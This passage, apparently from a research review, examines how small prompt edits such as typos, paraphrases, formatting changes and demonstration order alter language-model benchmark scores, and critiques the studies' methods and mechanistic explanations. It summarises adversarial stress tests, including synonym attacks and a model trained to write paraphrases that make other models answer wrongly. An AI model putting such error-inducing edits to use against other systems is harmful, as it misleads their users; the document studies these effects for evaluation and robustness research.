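| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

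Each loss is for the most harmful edit in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks. Opus 4.5, for example, lost 6.49 points with runs of extra spaces but only 4.28 with typos. The two values near zero in the last column don't show that every paraphrase raised those two models' scores by about two or three points.

The paper's headline loss of about 21% comes from Llama-3.1-8B, whose score halved when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. When the test included demonstrations, the same quotation marks left it with a score of 10.7%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its replies probably contained no answer that the scoring program could find.

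The typos were also much more frequent than in ordinary typing, since by default the program gave each word a 50% chance of being misspelt. Romanou and colleagues report that judges found 99.8% of a sample of word-level edits kept all the information needed for the answer, but the judges saw each edited question beside the original, which makes a garbled word easier to read.

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so Romanou and colleagues call its results a lower bound on how well it can perform. Spaces around punctuation, split words, merged words, a persona and an emotional phrase each lowered its score by a strangely similar amount, between 3.5 and 4.1 points, while padding lowered it by less than one. Something else that the runs had in common may have lowered the scores, as with the similarly even losses in Gourabathina and colleagues' diagnosis experiment.

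The choice of benchmarks adds more uncertainty. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrases ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points. For word-level edits, the interval was 4.2 to 10.1 points for Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table doesn't show which of the two is more robust.

On HumanEval, word-level edits cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8% and Qwen3-32B's from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied broken words from the question into their programs, which then wouldn't run. HumanEval questions include the opening lines of the function, so an edit can break code the model is supposed to continue. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen3-32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, but Llama-3.3-70B lost only 4.5 points to padding and gained almost 12 from augmentation.

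### Separating hard questions from sensitive models

A model can get a question wrong because the question is hard or because of its particular wording. Romanou and colleagues separate these causes by comparing results across all the variants of each question. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's average score across the variants of question *i*, and let *p̄* be the average of *p*ᵢ over all *n* questions.

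Squaring a 0 or a 1 doesn't change it, so the variance of all the scores is *p̄* − *p̄*². Subtracting the average of the squared shares and adding it back splits this into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

The item part is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The prompt part is large when the same question switches between right and wrong. Here is an invented example with two questions and four variants of each:

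| Question | Variants right | Share right | Item part | Prompt part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| Average | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, which is the sum of the two averages in the last row. Romanou and colleagues define brittleness as the prompt part divided by the total, which here is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds.

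Brittleness was roughly one half for most of the open models and somewhat more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. These shares are a poor measure of how often a user will get a different answer. If a model always gets 99 questions out of 100 right and gets the last one right in two variants out of four, its brittleness is 0.50, although its results on the other 99 questions never change.

On MMLU and GPQA, prompt changes accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues think this is because many models have mastered these tests, which leaves sensitivity to wording as the main difference between the models. That could be true of MMLU, but GPQA is much harder, and guessing would produce the same result. A model that guesses at random switches between right and wrong answers on every question, so almost all of its variance counts as prompt sensitivity.

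Each model also answered each variant only once, so the prompt part includes any random variation in the model's answers and is an upper bound on the effect of these edits. Suppose a model gets question B right half the time, however it is worded. Four runs of an identical prompt could then give two right answers and two wrong ones, and the formula would still count 0.125 as prompt sensitivity. Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which reduces this randomness but may not remove it.

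Running every prompt several times would separate the two effects. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), which has Claude Opus 4.8 analyse customer comments, runs each combination of prompt and question ten times. Even with repeated runs, brittleness would depend on which edits the testers chose, because harsher ones would raise it. It also does not count edits that change one wrong answer to another.

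### Can an edit change a leaderboard?

Companies and researchers often compare models by benchmark rank, and edits that harm some models more than others can change the ranking. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each task before and after each edit, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases.

A ranking counts as changed even if only two neighbouring models trade places, which with six models gives a rank correlation of 0.94. Without demonstrations, the average correlation was 0.82 for typos, equivalent to about three separate swaps. It was 0.67 for quotation marks and 0.63 for line breaks. Rankings were steadier when prompts included demonstrations, with a correlation of 0.95 for typos.

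Averages over several benchmarks are much more stable. In the published scores for open models tested without demonstrations, none of the six word-level edits changed the models' ranking by average score. Six of the other nine edits did, but each swapped only one pair of neighbouring models. In four of the six, the pair was the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, whose averages were less than two points apart before the edits. A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for choosing between two similar models, but small edits seldom make a clearly better model look worse overall.

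Combined edits can lower accuracy far more than single edits. Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to the MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B, and some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45%. The order of the edits also mattered because, for example, adding typos before splitting words produces different text from splitting the words first. This case study covered only one model, and quotation marks alone had hurt Qwen3-8B far more than either of the other Qwen models.

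### Does scale solve the problem?

Romanou and colleagues argue that larger models are no less affected, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lost about as many points as much smaller models. Typos lowered the scores of both GPT-5 and Llama-3.1-8B by 9.32 points. But guessing would score roughly 25% on these tests, and Llama started only about 18 points above that, so typos took away about half of its advantage over guessing, compared with about a fifth of GPT-5's.

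Comparing models from the same family also suggests that larger models are slightly less affected. Under the worst word-level edit, the Qwen models lost 9.3, 8.5 and 7.5 points, from smallest to largest, and the Llama models lost 9.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 7.1 to 7.5 at 70 billion. Padding did not show this pattern among the Qwen models, as the middle-sized one lost the most.

The best evidence that scale helps comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, who studied 50 open models. They split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from single words and from combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for instance, "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither does alone. They then made trivial changes to the prompt's template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers",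 and measured how much each important contribution changed. If a contribution is *I* before the change and *I*′ after it, the measure is the average of

$$\frac{|I-I'|}{(|I|+|I'|)/2}$$

This measure is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it reverses direction. Within each series of models, the larger ones were less sensitive. Qin and colleagues found the same when they paraphrased or reordered instructions for open-ended tasks. Models trained to follow instructions were almost always less sensitive than their base models. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were more sensitive than ordinary models, even when both used a similar number of weights per token.

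Larger models were less sensitive, but they were still affected. The least sensitive of the 50 models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27, which is still closer to the maximum than to zero. Most of the important contributions changed substantially even when the model's answer stayed the same, so the score isn't an error rate.

Other studies found less benefit from size. *LANTERN* (2026) reports no clear correlation between size and robustness among small open models. Models from different families also differ in training, which could hide a modest effect of size. Sadrieh concludes from earlier research that the instability "does not vanish with scale", but the most striking figure cited is the 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues found for Llama-2-70B-chat, now an old model.

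Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4. They changed one letter in about 10% of the words, replacing it with a character from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the letter next to it in the word. The table gives average accuracy (%) on four tests, which cover reading comprehension, physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and grade-school maths (GSM8K).

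| Model | Unedited | Wrong keys | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost fewer points than the small open models but about as many as the older GPT-4o. On GSM8K, swapped letters lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score by 13 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 28.

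Some of the edits in this study changed the question, because the program could alter digits as well as letters. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, a valid number that makes the expected answer wrong. In a sample of GSM8K problems that four open models had originally solved, 77% of the answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. The GSM8K losses therefore exaggerate the models' sensitivity to typos. Altered numbers are less likely to explain the 16 points GPT-5.4 lost to wrong-key typos on the test of physical common sense.

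Someone who searches for wording that causes errors can also still find it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that make another model answer factual questions incorrectly. The training used Qwen2.5-3B as the target, but the paraphrases also worked on GPT-5. On one dataset, a single paraphrase produced an error in about 10% of cases, and the worst of several did so in about 25%. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but all of them still had a noticeably higher error rate on the worst of several.

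These results suggest that larger models within a family are somewhat less sensitive, but they don't support the claim that scale solves the problem.

### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning before answering might help a model identify a typo and recover the intended word. Romanou and colleagues tested this by asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on questions with typos, missing common words or extra spaces.

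| Opus 4.5 | Unedited (%) | Edited (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00 | 89.21 | 2.79 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02 | 90.64 | 2.38 |

Reasoning reduced the average loss of accuracy by 0.41 points. This difference is statistically significant because the test used tens of thousands of questions, but it is very small. It almost disappears when measured as a relative increase in errors. The edits raised the error rate by about a third in both cases, from 8.00% to 10.79% without reasoning and from 6.98% to 9.36% with it. Reasoning made the model more accurate in general but did little to protect it from the edits.

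The losses are smaller here than in the main test, where the same three edits lowered Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 to 6.5 points. One possible reason is that the reasoning comparison left out questions where the program couldn't extract an answer, so some of the loss in the main test may have come from badly formatted replies. The comparison also pooled all the questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight.

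Romanou and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the edits don't spoil it. They had GPT-5 grade the reasoning from 0 to 100. Its grades were two or three points lower on edited questions, and they were higher when the final answer was right. However, GPT-5 had the correct answer when it graded, so it may have given lower grades to reasoning that led to a wrong one.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect in GPT-5.4. Wrong keys lowered its score by 9.3 points with reasoning off and 14.7 with reasoning set to high. They conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage by carrying an early misreading through more steps. The evidence is thin, because they used only 100 questions from each of the four tests, and the difference varied widely between tests. With reasoning, the loss grew from 6 to 23 points on choosing how a text continues, but shrank from 16 to 8 on physical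 common sense.

Reasoning can be worth using even when it makes a model more fragile. In another test by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 42% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 90% when it reasoned step by step. Swapping letters in the problems lowered the direct score to 40% and the reasoning score to 70%, which was still far higher.

### How current are the tests?

Recent papers may test older models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, published in June 2026, warns that small changes of wording can lead to dangerous medical advice. It tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three specialised medical models on samples of 100 questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of responses that the study counted as valid.

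| Model | Original | Words replaced | Sentences restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.23 | 96.12 | 94.20 |
| Llama 3 | 99.43 | 96.23 | 94.81 |
| BioLlama3 | 99.12 | 96.10 | 93.30 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.04 | 96.28 | 93.23 |
| BioBERT | 98.11 | 95.67 | 93.43 |

Replacing words lowers scores by about three points, and restructuring sentences lowers them by five or six. These losses are much smaller than the paper's abstract suggests. The medical models were no steadier than the general ones. In the paper's main example, a model correctly diagnoses a smoker's chronic lung disease but changes the diagnosis to fluid in the lungs after the sentences are restructured. That would be a serious error, but the study doesn't measure how often dangerous errors occurred.

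The figures are hard to interpret. A count out of 100 can't produce 99.23%, and the study doesn't explain the decimals. It is also unclear how ClinicalBERT and BioBERT produced the responses, since they are variants of BERT, which doesn't normally write answers. The study is weak evidence even about these old models and has no bearing on newer ones.

The stronger studies also tested models that have since been superseded, so the exact losses they measured may not apply to current models. *Brittlebench* used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can identify a text's author. There appear to be no published tests of example order, typos, synonyms or back-translation on models released in the second half of 2026.

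Some studies test newer models on similar prompt changes. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 234 items using a standard prompt and four variants. Its agreement with human judges ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The paper calls the model stable because the confidence intervals overlap, but each interval is at least 0.2 wide, so a moderate effect could go undetected. The variants also changed the content of the instructions, for example by adding a grading guide.

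Other recent work tests models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) tests models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 by introducing a disturbance partway through a scientific task. *AgentPerturb* (2026) disturbs the interactions of ten models from seven providers. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on undisturbed office tasks, but disturbances lowered Qwen3.8-Max's score by almost three times as much. With only 25 tasks in each benchmark, part of that difference could be chance. These disturbances also go well beyond rewording a prompt.

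## Why do models react to changes a human reader would ignore?

When a model picks the label with the highest probability, a small shift can change its answer if two labels are nearly tied. Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.52 for "negative" and 0.48 for "positive". A typo that moves 0.03 from "negative" to "positive" changes the label. If the probabilities had started at 0.95 and 0.05, the same shift would not change it.

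Inside the model, each possible next token has a score, called a logit, and the gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In this invented example, an edit moves the gap by 0.3 towards "positive" in three reviews:

| Probability of "negative" | Gap | Gap after the edit | Probability after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
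| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.64 | 0.93 |

Only the first review gets a new label. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves a general version of this for image classifiers. If an edit changes the answer, the original gap γ between the top two scores must satisfy

$$\gamma \;\le\; |\Delta_{\text{top}}| + \max_{j \ne \text{top}} |\Delta_j|$$

where Δ is the change in each score. The winning score has to fall, or a rival has to rise, by enough to close the gap between them. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it holds for any system that picks the highest score.

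Tests on language models fit this. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) sorted correct answers to French questions into four groups by the gap between the top two options. In all six models, answers in the group with the smallest gaps changed most often after an edit. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found something similar in a model that answers questions about medical images. When an answer that changed under paraphrase was paired with one that didn't, the model was originally less certain of the one that changed in about 82% of cases. Leaving out paraphrases that altered the meaning hardly changed that figure.

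A model's confidence is a less reliable guide to its accuracy when the question has been edited. In the French test, when Qwen3-14B's confidence was 40–50%, it answered 51% of the original questions correctly but only 34% of the heavily edited ones.

An edit can also push many answers in the same direction. In models that take both images and text, *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found that adding irrelevant text changed the gap between "yes" and "no" from *m* to roughly *am* + *b*, with the same *a* and *b* for a whole set of questions. For example, if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is −0.45, every "yes" with a gap below 0.5 becomes "no", and no answer changes from "no" to "yes". Badly ordered demonstrations had much the same effect on GPT-3, which could still rank the reviews but applied the wrong cut-off.

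### How far can the output move?

Closeness to the boundary explains which answers change, but not why a harmless edit moves the scores at all. A language model turns each token into a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, and then units called neurons process each position separately. The vector at each layer and position is called a hidden state. The last position's final hidden state determines the logits for the next token. Two wordings of a request generally give different hidden states, and so different logits.

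Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derived an approximate limit on how much a rewording can change the probability of an answer *y*. If the original prompt has hidden state *h*₀ and the reworded one *h*₁, then

$$\big|\log \pi(y\mid h_1) - \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\big| \;\lesssim\; \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi(y\mid h_0)\rVert \cdot \lVert h_1-h_0\rVert$$

where π is the model's probability. The gradient, written with the symbol ∇, measures how steeply the log-probability changes as the hidden state moves, and the other factor is how far it moves. With a gradient of size 0.02 and a distance of 50, the log-probability could change by at most about 1 nat, which would multiply or divide the probability by 2.7. The derivation treats the model's response as a straight line, then uses the fact that a step of a given length has the greatest effect when it points along the gradient.

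Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance between rewordings in eleven small models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In Llama-3.2-3B, the gradient shrank in later layers, but the distance grew from near zero to about 70, so the product of the two rose. An image classifier, by contrast, mostly moved pictures of the same class closer together. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

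The evidence for that conclusion is weak. They scaled the image classifier's vectors to length one before comparing them, which limits the distance to 2, so a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. That distance could grow just because the vectors get longer. The change in the answer's probability is also the same no matter which layer is analysed. If the inequality held exactly, the layer with the smallest product would set the limit on that change, and a larger product at another layer wouldn't raise it.

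### Which edits move the hidden states most?

Liu and Chu compared seven kinds of modification. The gradient depends only on the original prompt, so the bounds differ only because the distances differ.

| Modification | What changes |
|---|---|
| Early synonym | One token in the first half of the template |
| Late synonym | One token in the second half |
| Slight misalignment | A few tokens, so that some later ones change position |
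| Heavy misalignment | The order of the template's tokens |
| Typos | Letters in up to three words |
| Formatting errors | Up to three spaces, capitals or punctuation marks |
| Paraphrase | GPT-5.4 replaces one to three words |

In most tests, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Heavy misalignment always moved them further than slight misalignment. The paper's main text and an appendix contradict each other on whether misalignment has more effect than a single synonym. The effect of a synonym's position varied between model families.

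The typo and paraphrase tests changed similar numbers of words, so the number of changes doesn't explain the ranking. Liu and Chu think typos have more effect because they break up the usual tokens. But a large change in the hidden state doesn't necessarily produce a wrong answer.

Within each family, models with larger bounds also tended to change more answers across twelve prompt templates. However, this is weak evidence of a relationship, because each family had only two or three models and a straight line can be drawn through any two points.

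They also overwrote a model's hidden state at a chosen layer while it processed one prompt, using the hidden state from a reworded prompt, and measured the remaining difference in log-probability. For Qwen1.5-4B on science questions, the average difference fell from 2.49 nats to 1.66 when they overwrote the state a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 halfway and 0.73 three-quarters of the way. The difference also shrank in the other ten models.

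Some of this would happen in any model of this type. Replacing the hidden states at every position would have made the two runs identical from then on, so the difference would have been zero. The experiment presumably replaced only the last position's hidden state, so later layers could still bring in differences from the rest of the prompt. Fewer layers remain to do that when the replacement comes later. The experiment confirms that the hidden states carry the effect of rewording, but it doesn't show that distance makes some prompts more sensitive than others.

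### What happens to an edit as it passes through the layers?

Chan and colleagues compared synonyms with noisier edits inside GPT-2. The table shows the average surprisal per token, in nats, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. It was 3.92 for unedited text.

| Edit | 5% rate | 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 5.91 | 7.19 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 |
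| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 |

Typos at 5% and synonyms at 30% alter roughly similar numbers of words, but typos raised surprise by 2.0 nats and synonyms by 1.5. Part of the increase from typos may come from the misspelt words themselves, which are hard to predict, rather than from any effect on later text.

Random characters and typos also left GPT-2's hidden states least similar to the originals, while shuffling kept them comparatively similar. But the similarity score compares hidden states position by position. A typo often splits a word into more tokens, which shifts all the later tokens, so the score may be comparing different words. Synonyms can cause the same problem. The score can't show whether the effect of a typo fades or grows from layer to layer.

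Another of their measures, which doesn't require matching positions, estimates how many independent directions the hidden states vary in. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered this number in GPT-2's early layers, and replacing tokens at random raised it most. Synonyms changed it comparatively little. The two small Qwen2.5 models differed from GPT-2 in their early layers but followed broadly similar trends in later ones. These measurements show how the edits differ, but not what causes the errors.

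Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, used activation patching, which can trace an edit's effect through a model's layers. They ran a damaged prompt, replaced some of its hidden states with those from the clean prompt, and measured how much the score of the right answer changed. In a small model they trained on number sequences, restoring a damaged position in the first layer had about 20 times the effect of restoring an undamaged one. A few layers later, restoring undamaged positions had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all the effect came from the last position.

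The same shift appeared in five language models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, on text with scrambled spellings or replaced words. The influence of a damaged word therefore moves to the words around it and then to the position that produces the answer. Repairing the word in a late layer does little, because the other positions have already absorbed its effect. The spelling results are more relevant here, since the replacements substituted function words for other words and so removed information.

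Garg and Beck also tested a straight-line approximation like the one behind Liu and Chu's bound. It worked well a quarter of the way from the clean hidden state to the damaged one. Over the full distance, its errors in the final layer were six to eight times larger for prompts the model got wrong than for those it got right. The bound may therefore be least accurate for the failures it is meant to explain.

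### Do models have parts that correct typos?

Models often answer correctly despite a typo, which suggests that something inside them recovers the intended word. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, looked for neurons that do this. They gave models a definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word it defines, "cygnet". They misspelt "young" as "youneg", which splits into two tokens. For comparison, they also split the correct spelling into two tokens.

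They picked the 0.5% of neurons that responded most strongly to misspellings compared with both correctly spelt versions. This helps separate the response to wrong letters from the response to unusual token boundaries. Switching these neurons off in Google's Gemma 2 models gave the following accuracies, with correct spelling first and one typo second in each pair.

| Gemma 2 model | Unaltered (%) | Random neurons off (%) | "Typo neurons" off (%) |
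|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 100 / 86 | 98 / 87 | 84 / 73 |
| 9B | 100 / 93 | 99 / 96 | 93 / 90 |
| 27B | 100 / 95 | 98 / 94 | 96 / 91 |

The neurons matter, especially in the smallest model, but in all three models accuracy fell at least as much on correctly spelt definitions as on misspelt ones, so they seem to help with recognising words in general. Tsuji and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish neurons that correct a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

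The evidence for specialised attention heads is weaker. In the 27B model, switching off the heads that responded most to typos lowered accuracy on misspelt definitions to 67%, but switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 33%.

### Why does the order of demonstrations matter?

Most current language models use left-to-right attention, in which each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. An attention head gives position *j* a weight when it updates position *i*:

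$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij}+M_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik}+M_{ik})}, \qquad M_{ij}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } j\le i\\ -\infty & \text{if } j>i\end{cases}$$

Here *s* is how well the two positions match, and *M*, called the mask, reduces the weight of every later position to zero.

If "A warm, funny film" comes before "Two dull hours" in the prompt, the hidden states for the second review can include information about the first, but not the other way around. Swapping the reviews reverses this, so the model uses different vectors for the same two reviews when it processes the query.

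Some models let each token in the prompt use information from the tokens both before and after it. *Addressing Order Sensitivity of In-Context Demonstration Examples in Causal Language Models* (2024) found that left-to-right models were more sensitive than these to the order of examples on a film-review dataset and on MMLU. It gives the mask, which blocks information from later tokens, as a likely reason. That is plausible, but the two types of model can also differ in their training. Removing the mask wouldn't necessarily make order irrelevant either, because models also encode each token's position.

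The mask explains why order can matter, but not why GPT-3 favoured the latest label. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* looked for the cause of that preference in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts paired short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for a pleasant experience and "bar" for a bad one. In the middle layers, about twenty of Qwen's heads copy each sentence's category to the label that follows it. About ninety "reader" heads then compare the query's category with the stored ones and copy the matching labels.

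The reader heads give more weight to later demonstrations. Their matching score is 0.5 to 0.85 nats higher for the last label than for an otherwise identical first one, which gives the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention weight. Another 24 heads, called "brakes", work against the most recent label. Replacing their output with its average value, which removes their response to the particular prompt, biased Qwen toward whichever label came last.

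Removing the brakes also increased the right label's average lead over the wrong one by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, while removing 24 random heads increased it by only 0.22. The lead grew because the brakes, which correct a bias, push against labels that the model is copying even when those labels are right. They make the model less dependent on order but also reduce its average lead.

The cancellation is also imperfect. Reordering twelve demonstrations left Qwen's average lead unchanged but moved the lead by more than 1 nat on half the prompts. The average lead in this test was only 0.68 nats, which gives the right label a probability of 66% if the two labels are the only options. Losing 1 nat would reduce that to 42% and change the answer.

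No single head has much effect. In Llama, for example, removing any one head changed the lead by at most 0.12 nats, but removing a set of 24 brakes raised it by 1.90. In SmolLM3, three heads account for most of the effect of order. It isn't clear how models acquire brakes in training. Fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many demonstrations, where preferring the latest label lowers accuracy, didn't strengthen the brakes.

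GPT-3's strong preference for late labels could mean that the mechanisms that restrain this preference were weaker in GPT-3, but outside researchers can't test this because its weights aren't public. The circuit also covers only short sentences with two arbitrary labels, so it may not explain why example order affects worked solutions to maths problems.

### Do altered words draw attention away from the text?

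In *PromptRobust*, Zhu and colleagues suggest that an altered instruction distracts the model from the text it has to classify. They scored each word by the size of the gradient at that word and by how much the loss changed when they deleted it. When the instruction was unaltered, informative words in the query, such as "lazy" in an unfavourable review, scored highest. In one failure, a typo turned "Determine" into "Qetermine", and the misspelt word scored highly while "awful" lost importance. In another, a random string seemed to draw attention away from "good".

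They call both scores attention, but the scores measure how much the output depends on each word, not the weight an attention head gives it. Deleting "Qetermine" can show that the word affects the answer, but not that it does so by reducing the influence of "awful".

The choice of examples is a bigger problem, because Zhu and colleagues show cases that the model got right with the original instruction and wrong with the altered one. If altered words also score highly when the answer stays right, a high score doesn't explain the failures. The typo attacks also make high scores more likely, because they choose words whose removal has a large effect on the output.

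A better test would restore the original attention weights while leaving the typo in place, then check whether the model answers correctly again. Until someone does this, distraction plausibly describes some failures but hasn't been shown to cause them.

### Which explanations have been tested by intervention?

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change something inside a model and measure the result. These are the interventions in the studies above:

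| Explanation | Intervention | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states carry the effect of rewording | Copy them from one prompt to another | GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 3.2 (up to 4B) |
| The effect of a damaged word moves to other positions | Restore clean hidden states | Gemma 3 and 4, OLMo 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 (1B to 32B) |
| Some neurons help with typos | Switch them off | Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 (1B to 32B) |
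| Some heads offset the pull of the latest label | Remove their contribution | Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Left-to-right attention makes models more sensitive to order | None | – |
| Altered words divert attention | None | – |

Near ties change first because they are close to the decision boundary. This follows from how the model picks an answer, so it needs no such test.

Researchers have done less of this work on rewording whole sentences. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier findings on paraphrases as "largely behavioral", meaning they cover what models output but not how they produce it. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) uses activation patching on Hindi and Malayalam questions with rearranged wording. It puts back the hidden states from the original question for different kinds of word, to see which ones restore the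 right answer.

All the models in the table have public weights. Only OpenAI and Anthropic can overwrite the hidden states of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, respectively, so these explanations remain untested on the strongest models in *Brittlebench*.

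## How much of the measured effect is real?

Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and 74% after someone edits the prompt. Sensitivity to wording may not account for the whole six-point drop. The edit may have damaged some of the questions, or the scoring program may have rejected correct replies. The two prompts could even be equally good, and the drop due to chance.

### Do the altered prompts keep their meaning?

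Zhu and colleagues showed five volunteers 100 altered instructions beside the originals and asked whether each pair meant the same thing. The volunteers accepted at least 85% of the altered instructions. They accepted one full of typos ("deciRe if it is grammXatically correct") and rejected one that told the model to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'". They also accepted a change from "Resolve the following mathematical question" to "Resolve the following mathematical answer", which is hard to defend.

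Zhu and colleagues also recalculated their results without the rejected prompts. The performance drop rate (PDR) for BERT-Attack fell from 0.40 to 0.28 on RTE and from 0.42 to 0.39 on maths, but stayed at 0.34 on MNLI. With the 13 datasets weighted equally, the PDR fell by about 15%, so most of the loss remained.

However, the recalculation also changed the results of attacks that the volunteers never judged. One of these attacks adds a random string and leaves the original instruction intact, yet its PDR on MRPC fell from 0.24 to 0.13. The volunteers saw only 100 of the 4,788 altered prompts, and removing the 15 or so they rejected could hardly change so many averages. The paper doesn't explain what else it excluded.

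The 99.8% figure in *Brittlebench* comes mostly from GPT-5's judgments. Romanou and colleagues had it check 2,400 questions with typos, missing words, or split or merged words. It flagged only five as having lost something crucial, for example because an edit had broken up "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample of 35 questions for each benchmark and type of edit, and agreed with GPT-5 in 94% of cases.

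The 94% agreement suggests that the experts judged more questions to be damaged than GPT-5 did. If GPT-5 flagged almost no questions, nearly all the disagreements must be questions that only the experts considered damaged, which would put the experts' rate of damage at around 6%. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about four points and GPT-5's by about nine, so damaged questions could explain a good part of the loss. They may not explain all of it, because a model can still answer a damaged question correctly and the rate of damage may differ between types of edit.

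Synonym attacks on older classifiers did much worse in an independent check. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28, and another synonym attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A second audit, *Elephant in the Room* (2020), found that most attacks fooled the classifier but often produced unnatural text that no longer fit its original label.

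Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits until people generally agreed that the meaning survived. This required a similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the old and new sentences, compared with the 0.6 and 0.84 that Zhu and colleagues had used. Morris's team also added a grammar checker. The table shows how often each version fooled a BERT classifier.

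| Dataset | Original limits (%) | Stricter limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

The limits on meaning caused most of the fall in success rate. Removing the word-similarity limit brought the rate back up to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points. Success rates around 90% therefore depended on loose limits. The fall doesn't show that most of the original attacks had changed the meaning, because a sentence-similarity limit of 0.98 also rejects many good synonyms.

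### Wrong answers or unreadable ones?

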